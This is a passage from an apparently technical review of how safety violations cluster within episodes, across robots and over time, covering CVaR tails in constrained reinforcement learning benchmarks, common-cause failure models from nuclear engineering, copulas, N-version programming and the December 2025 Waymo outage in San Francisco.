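The factor in square brackets measures overdispersion, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if the steps were independent. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance and a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by 11. The correlation in the loading yard is only about 0.09, even though every violation there falls on a crowded day. An experimenter who saw such a small number might reasonably treat the steps as independent, and would then estimate the yard's CVaR as 16 instead of 100.

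### How clustered the costs are in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results show how far a simulated robot's violations can be from independent. The table covers all five standard algorithms, in episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. Each row is an average of one to four training runs. The last two columns are calculated from the reported means and CVaRs, assuming that each step has a cost of zero or one.

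| Algorithm and task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR if steps were independent | Share of all cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 60 | 24% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 59 | 23% |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 65 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 68 | 42% |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 27 | 73% |
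| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 103 | 40% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 64 | 89% |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 102 | 29% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 94 | 45% |

The measured tails are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Assuming independent steps would understate them by a factor of about two to seven, and because the factor varies, the assumption would also change the ranking of the algorithms. Under that assumption, CPO would look by far the safest on PointGoal1, with a CVaR of 27, but its measured CVaR is 139, which is worse than three of the other four algorithms.

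A weak correlation between steps is enough to produce these tails. For TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the cost would have a variance of about 45 if steps were independent. If CVaR and the standard deviation are related roughly as they are in a Gaussian, the measured tail implies a standard deviation of $(110-47)/1.755\approx36$. The variance is then about 1,290, or 29 times as large, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.03. This estimate is rough because costs cannot be negative and their distribution is probably skewed. Even so, CVaR at 0.1 can be at most three standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation must be at least about 0.009.

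The final column of the table has a natural limit. The worst tenth of episodes contributes $0.1\times\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)$ to the mean, and the remaining episodes cannot contribute less than zero, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)\le 10\,\mathbb{E}[C].$$

Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, reached this limit on PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box. Its mean cost was 20 and its CVaR was 204, a ratio that exceeds ten only because of rounding. Nearly all the cost therefore fell in the worst tenth of episodes. The mean was within the budget, and if costs had been independent across steps, the same mean would have given a CVaR of about 28, just over the budget.

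### Four attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming next tested whether stronger constraints could bring the tail within budget without losing the return. They used 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, from four families of methods:

- In feasibility gating, a critic predicts whether violations lie ahead. The agent pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can stay safe, and elsewhere it minimises the predicted violation.
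- With the budget as part of the state, the agent observes how much of the episode's budget remains. Once it has overspent, a penalty replaces the task reward.
- A tail-driven weight on cost rises and falls with the CVaR of the ten most recent training episodes, or with their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

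All four failed in the same way. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 PointGoal1 policies with full test results was tail-safe. On PointButton1, which was used only for the tail-driven weight and the quantile critic, the return was near zero and CVaR was between 200 and 420.

This is fairly good evidence that the failure is not peculiar to one algorithm, but each configuration was trained only once. The tail-driven weight was also based on very little data, since CVaR at 0.1 over ten episodes is just the cost of the worst episode. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to visit, which would make it hard to penalise danger without penalising progress. That could explain the lost return, but it doesn't explain why a robot that no longer pursues its goal still has a large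 tail cost. A robot that stops inside a hazard would have both a low return and a large tail cost, because it would earn nothing and incur a cost at every step.

The two-hazard policy in their hazard-count test, which used OQ-SAC on PointGoal1, fits this description. That policy broke the pattern of rising tail costs.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
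| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only six of the 100 test episodes exceeded the budget. The ten worst episodes had 1,162 violations in total. Four of them were within budget and contributed at most 100, so the other six averaged at least 177 each. With one hazard, ten episodes exceeded the budget, but they averaged only 40.9 violations. Counting unsafe episodes would therefore make the two-hazard policy look safer, although its ten worst episodes had almost three times as many violations.

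Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how cost built up during 40 episodes of one OQ-SAC policy per task. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations accumulated over much of the episode. This could come from a few long stays in hazards or many short entries in an awkward layout.

### Better results with speed limits

The same study had much more success with walking robots, which incur one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, and in four of five on Walker2d, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. It combines a quantile cost critic with optimistic exploration, which collects more data on actions that might turn out better than expected. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Tetteh and Fleming also tested one variant with an average-cost penalty instead of the CVaR penalty and another without optimistic exploration.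 Both variants were still tail-safe, so neither the CVaR penalty nor the exploration was essential on those two robots.

Lowering the average-cost target was simpler and also worked for SAC-Lagrangian. Training with a target of 10 on HalfCheetah, or 5 on Hopper, produced policies with a CVaR of zero. A lower target can help because CVaR is at most ten times the mean, although the mean would have to be 2.5 or less to guarantee a CVaR no higher than 25. Each result came from a single training run, and none of the targets tested made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

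WCSAC was tail-safe on two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, but performed well only on HalfCheetah, where it had no violations and a return of 2,756, close to OQ-SAC's 2,868. On Ant, its return was −683 compared with OQ-SAC's 2,656, so it had not learned the task. It was not tail-safe on Walker2d, where its CVaR averaged 34, or on Hopper, where it averaged 180.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce safe, high-return episodes. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes, with a high return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe with a high return. Part of the association between such episodes and tail control follows from the definition, though, since a policy with a CVaR at 0.1 within budget must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget. The association also doesn't explain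 why some tasks allow such episodes and others don't. As Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so their study cannot separate the kind of task from the way its costs cluster. Most results rest on three training runs, and each estimate of CVaR uses only ten episodes.

Other experiments suggest that navigation tails are easier to control under some conditions. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a modified PointGoal1 with 400 steps and a budget of 10. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 35.1 and a CVaR at 0.25 of 31.0. Their method, ORAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted into OQ-SAC, had a return of 32.8 (about 7% lower) and a CVaR of 10.0 (about two thirds lower).

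The two studies allow the same number of violations per step, but McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million. They also made each simulated step longer, so a robot may leave a hazard in fewer steps. In addition, they measured a milder tail. A CVaR of 10 at level 0.25 is compatible with a CVaR of up to 25 at level 0.1, which would be well over their budget. Even so, their results make it doubtful that hazards in a navigation task always force a choice between return and a safe tail.

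### Frailty, persistence and contagion

Violations can cluster for at least three reasons. One is frailty, a hidden factor that is drawn once per episode and raises or lowers the violation rate throughout. An awkward layout of hazards, for example, can raise the rate for a whole episode. McCarthy and colleagues tested a pure case of frailty in a maze where a guard blocks the short path in 10% or 15% of episodes. The agent cannot see whether the guard is there. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long path always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which is within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at 0.05 is 20.

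Persistence means a violation, once started, tends to continue. The robot might enter a hazard and need many steps to get out. McCarthy and colleagues also used a building-control task with power cuts that last several steps. Persistence differs from frailty because the danger passes, so an episode with one long violation may be safe before and after it.

Contagion means that one violation makes later ones more likely. For example, a collision could bend a robot's wheel, making it harder for the robot to steer away from the next person. A hidden problem that causes both collisions can look like contagion. The most direct way to tell the two apart is to cause a violation deliberately and observe what follows.

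*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's early errors cause later ones. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to words, and asked it to keep a running total as they supplied one word per turn. They replaced its earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Because the researchers had chosen the errors, a hidden difficulty in the task could not have caused both the early and late mistakes. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was free of errors, so earlier errors explained only part of the decline. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by errors in the history.

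### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter may not be able to tell why violations cluster from the number per episode, however many episodes they run. Rockhold and Kilpatrick (1981), in *Methods of Discrimination Among Stochastic Models of the Negative Binomial Distribution*, studied this problem in records of illness. In one of their models, people differ in how prone they are to illness (frailty). In another, each illness raises the chance of the next (contagion), and in a third, illnesses come in spells (roughly, persistence). All three can give exactly the same distribution for the number of illnesses per person.

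Rockhold and Kilpatrick distinguished between the models by splitting the observation period in half. If illnesses come in spells, the number of illnesses in one half does not help predict the number in the other. If people differ in proneness, the two numbers are positively correlated but have the same average. With contagion, they are also positively correlated, but the average is higher in the second half. In simulations of 1,000 patients, the tests had a false alarm rate close to the intended 5% in most settings.

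The same comparison works for a robot's episodes. The table shows what each cause would look like if it alone produced the mean of 47 and variance of about 1,290 estimated for TRPO-Lagrangian. For frailty, the violation rate varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. For persistence, the robot moves between a safe and an unsafe state with fixed probabilities. For contagion, each violation raises the later violation rate by the same amount.

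| Calculated for an episode of 1,000 steps | Frailty | Persistence | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run of violations | 1.1 steps | 16 steps | 1.2 steps |
| Separate runs per episode | 44 | 3 | 41 |
| Correlation between costs in the two halves | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Share of violations in the second half | 50% | 50% | 84% |

An experimenter who stored only each episode's total cost would see the same mean and variance in every column. Either the run lengths or the correlation between halves is enough to identify persistence, and 100 episodes can estimate that correlation to within about 0.2. Frailty and contagion differ mainly in when the violations occur.

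These signs are less clear on a real task. A robot may start in open space and reach the hazards only later, so more violations would fall in the second half even without contagion. Rockhold and Kilpatrick also point out that their tests cannot distinguish proneness from contagion that weakens over time. In a simulator, the experimenter can distinguish them by intervening, as Sinha and colleagues did. For example, the experimenter could put copies of the robot in the same layout, force a violation in half of them, and compare the later violation rates once all the robots were clear of the hazard.

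### The longest unsafe run

One published safety metric does use run lengths. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) to measure how dangerous an agent is during training. For a batch $D$ of episodes, they calculate

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau},$$

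where $d_\tau^{\max}$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode $\tau$ and $l_\tau$ is the episode's length. EMCC is the average of this quantity over batches. Their reported version averages only the highest tenth of batches, separately for each third of training. A score of 0.2 means that the longest unsafe runs in those batches took up a fifth of an episode on average.

The table compares two algorithms on two navigation tasks. In PointCircle1, the robot must drive in a circle without crossing a boundary. WCSAC was set to control CVaR at 0.5.

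| Task and method | Cost per training step | EMCC, last third of training | Mean cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.21 | 182 |
| PointCircle1, WCSAC | 0.18 | 0.64 | 93 |
| PointGoal1, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.06 | 0.10 | 57 |
| PointGoal1, WCSAC | 0.16 | 0.34 | 42 |

On both tasks, WCSAC had a lower mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian after training but much longer unsafe stretches late in training. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether a robot that often briefly crosses a boundary ranks as safer than one that occasionally stays beyond it. WCSAC also earned very little reward on these tasks (1.3 and −5.1, compared with 57.5 and 25.7 for SAC-Lagrangian), so its long unsafe stretches were not just bad luck for an otherwise careful policy. Each figure averages three training runs, and the costs after training come from only ten episodes per run.

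The PointGoal1 figures also help explain the tails that Tetteh and Fleming found. SAC-Lagrangian had nearly the same return in the two studies, 25.7 and 25.4. Its EMCC of 0.10 corresponds to about 100 consecutive unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Frailty alone could not plausibly produce such a run, because even in a layout where half of all steps were unsafe, independent draws would give a longest run of only about nine steps. Persistence therefore probably accounts for much of the tail on this task, although Eckel and colleagues measured agents that were still exploring.

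EMCC scores are not always comparable between algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC collect one episode per batch, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collect 10 or 20. The score takes the maximum within each batch, then uses the worst tenth of batches. With one episode per batch, this is the worst tenth of episodes, but with ten it is roughly the worst 1%. The same policy would therefore look more dangerous with larger batches. TRPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.39 on PointGoal1 is almost four times SAC-Lagrangian's, but batch size may partly explain the difference.

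A low EMCC can also be misleading. Eckel and colleagues built a small task, Circle2D, in which the robot gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a forbidden circle. On three of its four levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took the shortest path to the centre. They recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost, which for this policy was about 9, above the limit of 5.

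*CSPO* (2026) reports a "violation frequency" and a "time to safety", both counted in training epochs whose average cost is above the limit. These metrics describe how quickly the learning algorithm recovers, not whether violations cluster within an episode. A policy could do well on both while spending hundreds of consecutive steps in a hazard.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

When violations persist across steps, an agent can reduce them by entering hazards less often or by leaving sooner. Suppose an agent averages three entries per episode and 16 steps per stay, for a mean cost of 48. Halving either the number of entries or the length of each stay reduces the mean to 24. If entries are independent and the chance of leaving is the same at every step, the standard deviation is about 27 with fewer entries and about 19 with shorter stays. An agent that escapes quickly therefore has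 a lighter tail for the same mean. This advantage does not appear when a generator draws violations independently, because leaving a hazard sooner has no effect on the next draw.

A recovery policy can intervene during an episode instead of only penalising the agent afterwards. *SafeExplorer* (2026) compares this approach with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on walking robots, where each fall costs 1. The recovery approach had the highest reward of the three in every environment. The two constrained algorithms met their cost limit on HalfCheetah, but their costs reached up to 19 times the limit on the harder robots. On the four-legged Go1, CPO's average cost was 0.96 against a limit of 0.05. These figures count falls, so they support using recovery to prevent violations but do not show whether it shortens them.

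In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, the agent incurs the whole cost as soon as it meets the hidden guard, so a recovery policy would not help and the agent has to choose the long path in advance. ORAC learned to do so in all ten training runs when the guard's probability was 15% and in eight when it was 10%. WCSAC learned it in six and three runs, respectively, and the risk-neutral agent in none. If the hidden factor became apparent gradually, as a crowded yard would, the agent could treat early violations as a warning and change its route.

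When one violation causes later ones (contagion), the priority is to stop after the first and repair whatever it damaged. A robot with a bent wheel should not continue its shift, even if the route ahead is clear. Under frailty alone, the same repair would not prevent later violations, because the first one did not cause them.

The agent in the building task cannot prevent a power cut, but it can store energy in a battery beforehand and so limit the temperature violations during one. WCSAC and ORAC had almost the same CVaR at 0.05 over a simulated month, 700 and 703. During power cuts, however, the temperature was outside the permitted range on 70% of steps with WCSAC and 65% with ORAC. Even the risk-neutral agent's CVaR, 861, was only 11% above its mean of 773. Although the power cuts cluster, most of the monthly cost is common to good and bad months, so CVaR of the total is a weak test of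 how well an agent prepares for the cuts.

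## Failures shared by constraints, agents and periods

Failures can cluster across robots as well as within an episode. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of the parcel robot, and each robot breaks down on 1% of days. If the breakdowns are independent, the probability that ten or more robots fail on a given day is about 8 in 100 million.

Now suppose that a common shock, such as a power cut, occurs on one day in 1,000 and stops each robot with probability 0.5. If each robot fails on 0.95% of the other days, its overall failure rate is still 1%. The table compares the two fleets, counting each failed robot as one unit of cost.

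| Calculated for 100 robots | Independent failures | Shock on one day in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two robots | 0 | 0.024 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| CVaR at 0.001 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing one robot cannot distinguish these fleets, because its failures follow the same pattern in both. If a new controller lowered the second fleet's failure rate to 0.9% without protecting it from the shock, a test of single robots would wrongly rank that fleet as safer.

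Measuring the correlation between pairs of robots helps, but does not settle the matter. For two failures with probability $p$ and correlation $r$,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=p^2+r\,p(1-p),$$

which says nothing about ten robots failing together. Suppose that instead of a rare, severe shock, the fleet has a mild one on 10% of days, when each robot fails with probability 0.057, compared with 0.0048 on other days. The average and the pair correlation are the same as before. But ten or more failures now occur on about 6 days in 1,000, and 20 or more on only about 7 days in 100 million. With the severe shock, both happen on about one day in 1,000.

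### The beta factor

Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. The simplest model of them splits each component's failure probability $p$ into a shared part, $\beta p$, and an independent part, $(1-\beta)p$. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail. For two safeguards, the probability that both fail is approximately

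$$\beta p+\bigl[(1-\beta)p\bigr]^2 .$$

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail with probability 0.00108. This is about eleven times the probability if their failures were independent, which is 0.0001.

Adding a third identical safeguard then reduces the probability of total failure only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas it would make total failure 100 times less likely if failures were independent. The relative error from assuming independence also grows as each safeguard becomes more reliable. With $\beta$ still at 0.1 and $p$ at 0.1%, two safeguards fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

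### Shared failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants keep duplicate pumps, valves and generators, and US regulators have collected records of their shared failures for decades. They summarise these records with alpha factors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define the alpha factor $\alpha_k$ as the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ components of a group fail from the same cause:

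$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of such events and $m$ is the size of the group. Unlike the beta factor, this allows a shared cause to disable only part of the group.

Using experience from 1997 to 2015, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) estimate in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* that about 2% of events in a typical pair of components disable both. In a group of three, about 0.5% disable all three. The highest values are for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's water intake. In a pair of these screens, 14.6% of clogging events disable both.

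An alpha factor counts events, whereas $\beta$ counts component failures, so an event that disables both components of a pair counts once toward $\alpha_2$ but twice toward $\beta$. The equivalent $\beta$ is therefore $2\alpha_2/(\alpha_1+2\alpha_2)$, or about 0.04 for the typical pair and 0.25 for the screens. If each component failed 1% of the time, both components of the typical pair would fail together about five times as often as they would if failures were independent, and the screens about 26 times as often. All three components of a typical group of three would fail together about 140 times as often as under independence.

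How strongly component failures are linked also depends on their cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the alpha factor for a pair is 0.011 across all causes but 0.035 for environmental ones. They caution that the estimates for separate causes combine data from dissimilar components.

These figures could overstate the danger in a modern plant. Recorded common-cause events fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and Kvarfordt report that the typical alpha factor for a pair was twice as high in data from 1991 to 2005. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also warn that modelling uncertainties can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures. The data are more useful as evidence that shared failures matter than as a source of numbers for robots.

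### Common shocks over time

The Marshall–Olkin model, which Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, describes when failures happen. Each component has its own source of fatal shocks, and a further source strikes several components at once. For two components with individual shock rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and a common rate $\lambda_{12}$, the failure times $T_1$ and $T_2$ satisfy

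$$\Pr(T_1>t_1,\,T_2>t_2)=\exp\bigl[-\lambda_1t_1-\lambda_2t_2-\lambda_{12}\max(t_1,t_2)\bigr].$$

The maximum appears because the two components survive to their respective times only if no common shock arrives before the later time. Component 1 fails at a total rate of $\lambda_1+\lambda_{12}$, so its failure times alone are not enough to determine how much of that rate comes from common shocks. The probability that the first failure involves both components is $\lambda_{12}/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_{12})$.

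Suppose two robots each fail once every 100 days on average, and a tenth of each robot's failures come from common shocks. The probability that both survive a 100-day season is 0.150, compared with 0.135 if their failures were independent. Shared failures therefore help when a job needs both robots, because the failures happen on fewer separate occasions, but they hurt when one robot is the backup for the other.

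The full model has a shock rate for every possible group of components, which means three rates for two components, seven for three and about $10^{30}$ for a fleet of 100. In practice, engineers have to keep only the shocks they can name, such as a power cut at one site or a faulty software update. They can also let a shock disable each component with some probability instead of with certainty, as in the fleet example.

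### Copulas and tail dependence

Shock models suit failures that either happen or do not. For quantities that vary continuously, such as the daily costs of two robots, a copula describes how they are linked. It replaces each quantity $X_i$ with its rank, $U_i=F_i(X_i)$, where $F_i$ is the quantity's distribution function, and gives the joint distribution of the ranks:

$$C(u_1,u_2)=\Pr(U_1\le u_1,\,U_2\le u_2).$$

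An experimenter can therefore choose each robot's cost distribution separately from the dependence between the robots. A Gaussian copula has the dependence structure of correlated Gaussian variables, and a t copula has that of a multivariate Student's t distribution. Either can join variables with individual distributions of any shape.

Tail dependence measures how strong the link remains in extreme cases. For high costs it is

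$$\lambda=\lim_{u\to1}\Pr(U_2>u\mid U_1>u).$$

For a Gaussian copula with correlation $\rho$ below 1, $\lambda$ is zero. For a t copula with $\nu$ degrees of freedom,

$$\lambda=2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $t_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of Student's t with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With $\nu=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, this gives about 0.25. The table shows the probability that one robot has an extreme day given that the other does, calculated for the same $\rho$.

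| Extreme day | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The Gaussian and t copulas are hard to tell apart in the worst tenth of days, where most tests measure CVaR. In the worst thousandth, a joint extreme is about five times as likely under the t copula as under the Gaussian. An experimenter who fits a Gaussian copula to ordinary days could therefore match most of the data and still greatly underestimate the probability of joint extremes.

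The t copula retains tail dependence because one random factor scales both quantities, much as a storm might make every robot's behavior more erratic. Even at $\rho=0$, with four degrees of freedom, tail dependence is about 0.08, so zero correlation does not establish that two robots are independent.

### Separate programs and identical policies

Separately written programs can share mistakes, as copies of one policy might be expected to. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and accepts the majority's answer, on the assumption that separate programmers make different mistakes.

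Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification. They ran each version through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software. The versions were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem in their experiment. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

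Differences in difficulty could explain such a result. Suppose input $x$ defeats a randomly chosen program with probability $\theta(x)$, and each program's average failure rate is $p$. Two programs written without any contact both fail with probability

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2]=p^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(x)),$$

which is above $p^2$ whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, let 1% of inputs be hard, and let each program fail on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. A majority vote among three of them fails on 0.028%, an improvement by a factor of about 3.6. With independent failures, the factor would be more than 300. Three identical copies would gain nothing from voting, so diversity is still useful, even though it falls far short of independence.

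Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with generating many. Versions from one model might share that model's tendencies as well as the specification, which would reduce the benefit of having several.

A fleet of robots that runs one trained policy is like the identical copies. If the policy never learned to recognise a person in a reflective coat, every robot has the same blind spot. But if each robot meets such a coat occasionally and at random, the failures happen on different days. They coincide when something exposes the whole fleet at once, such as the company issuing reflective coats to all its staff.

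### When many robotaxis stop together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and some vehicles waited at intersections.

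In a filing to the state's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. The vehicles drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

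The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles. It also reports that at least three vehicles hindered emergency services, and that one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo's vehicles shared a pool of remote assistants, and a shared resource can fail suddenly as a fleet grows. Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants it had, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 vehicles normally send 400 requests an hour and the assistants can answer 600. If a power cut triples the requests to 1,200, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request has to wait another hour for an answer. With 200 vehicles and the same staff, the power cut would produce only 300 requests an hour, which the assistants could handle without a lasting backlog. Testing one vehicle at a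 dark signal would not reveal this problem.

The timing fits this explanation. The first signals failed around noon, but Waymo says its vehicles had no notable trouble until requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. It suspended the service about an hour later. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked during smaller outages.

Stopped robotaxis can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points to images of this happening and argues that a system that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing them.

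A shared failure can also start inside the fleet. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers stuck for up to two hours. The police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). That description is too vague to show whether the fault lay in the vehicles' software, a network or a central server.

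Power grids have the same weakness. In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze equipment and disrupted gas supplies at many power plants, just as people needed more electricity for heating. Multiplying the plants' ordinary outage rates would have made so many simultaneous failures look almost impossible.

### Several constraints with one cause

In reinforcement learning, one bad state can break several safety rules at once. A parcel robot that skids on ice might hit a person, leave its permitted area and fall over. Most constrained methods give each rule its own limit. For example, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, require every cost to satisfy

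$$\mathbb{E}[C_j]+k_a\,\mathrm{Std}[C_j]\le d_j ,$$

where $C_j$ is the discounted cost for rule $j$ and $d_j$ is its budget. The left side is the Gaussian formula for CVaR. When a policy breaks some of the limits, their algorithm corrects for all the rules in one update instead of one rule at a time. On walking robots with several constraints, it needed about half as many training steps as the next-best methods to satisfy them all. That is useful for training, but separate limits do not restrict how often the costs coincide.

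Suppose three rules each produce a cost of 20 in 10% of episodes and zero in the others. Each cost has a CVaR of 20 at level 0.1, within a budget of 25, but the joint outcome can still vary widely.

| How the three costs occur | Episodes with any violation | CVaR at 0.1 of the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 30% | 20 |
| Independently | 27% | 26 |
| Always together | 10% | 60 |

Which case is worst depends on the harm. Violations are better clustered together if any single one ruins the shift, but better spread apart if the damage adds up or if people can recover from one problem but not from three. The separate limits still cap the CVaR of the total cost, because it cannot exceed the sum of the individual CVaRs, which is 60 here. A designer who needs a lower figure can add a constraint on the total cost.

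Sensors can also fail from a shared cause. Suppose a robot has three cameras, each of which misses a person 1% of the time, and it stops if at least two of them detect someone. If the misses are independent, the robot fails to stop about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose half of each camera's misses come from fog, which is present 1% of the time and makes each camera miss half the people. The robot then fails to stop about 50 times in 10,000, or 17 times as often. In fog, the three cameras together miss as many people as one camera would. Replacing one camera with radar, which fog affects much less, would probably help more than adding a fourth camera.

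### Conditions that last for months

Weather, traffic and wear can raise the risk for a whole season. Suppose a robot has an accident on 1% of shifts in ordinary months and 5% in icy months, and a quarter of the year is icy, so its average rate is 2%. If an experimenter picks the season at random for each one-shift test episode, every episode has the correct average accident rate, but the test has no sustained icy period. The probability of five or more accidents in 90 shifts is about 3.5% at a constant 2% rate, but 47% if all 90 shifts are icy.

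Driving simulations give a rough idea of how strong such links can be. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested one standard agent in four traffic regimes with different densities and interactions between vehicles. On a merging task, the agent crashed in 11.2% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between regimes. Dividing the variance between regimes by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average crash rate, gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.04 between two episodes in the same regime. The number of crashes in 100 episodes from one randomly chosen regime would then have about five times the variance expected if episodes were independent. This estimate rests on only four regimes and includes some sampling error.

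Tomashevskiy then added a shield, a program that checks each action and replaces it if the predicted safety cost exceeds a limit. The shield sets this limit by dividing the remaining safety budget by the number of steps left, and lowers it further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The comparison included only the unshielded agent, so it does not show whether adapting the limit works better than keeping it fixed.

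The beta factor is relevant again here because a shield is a second safeguard. Tomashevskiy's safety guarantee requires an accurate cost estimate and a safe alternative action. If the shield and the policy rely on the same sensors, both fail when those sensors miss a vehicle.

An agent that keeps learning as conditions change may also forget how to behave when old conditions return. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) built tests for this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one, the HalfCheetah robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. After every million steps, the simulator removes a leg or restores the robot, so the intact robot and each kind of damage return later. Another damages a four-legged robot in a similar way, and a third asks a robotic arm to do a series of tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

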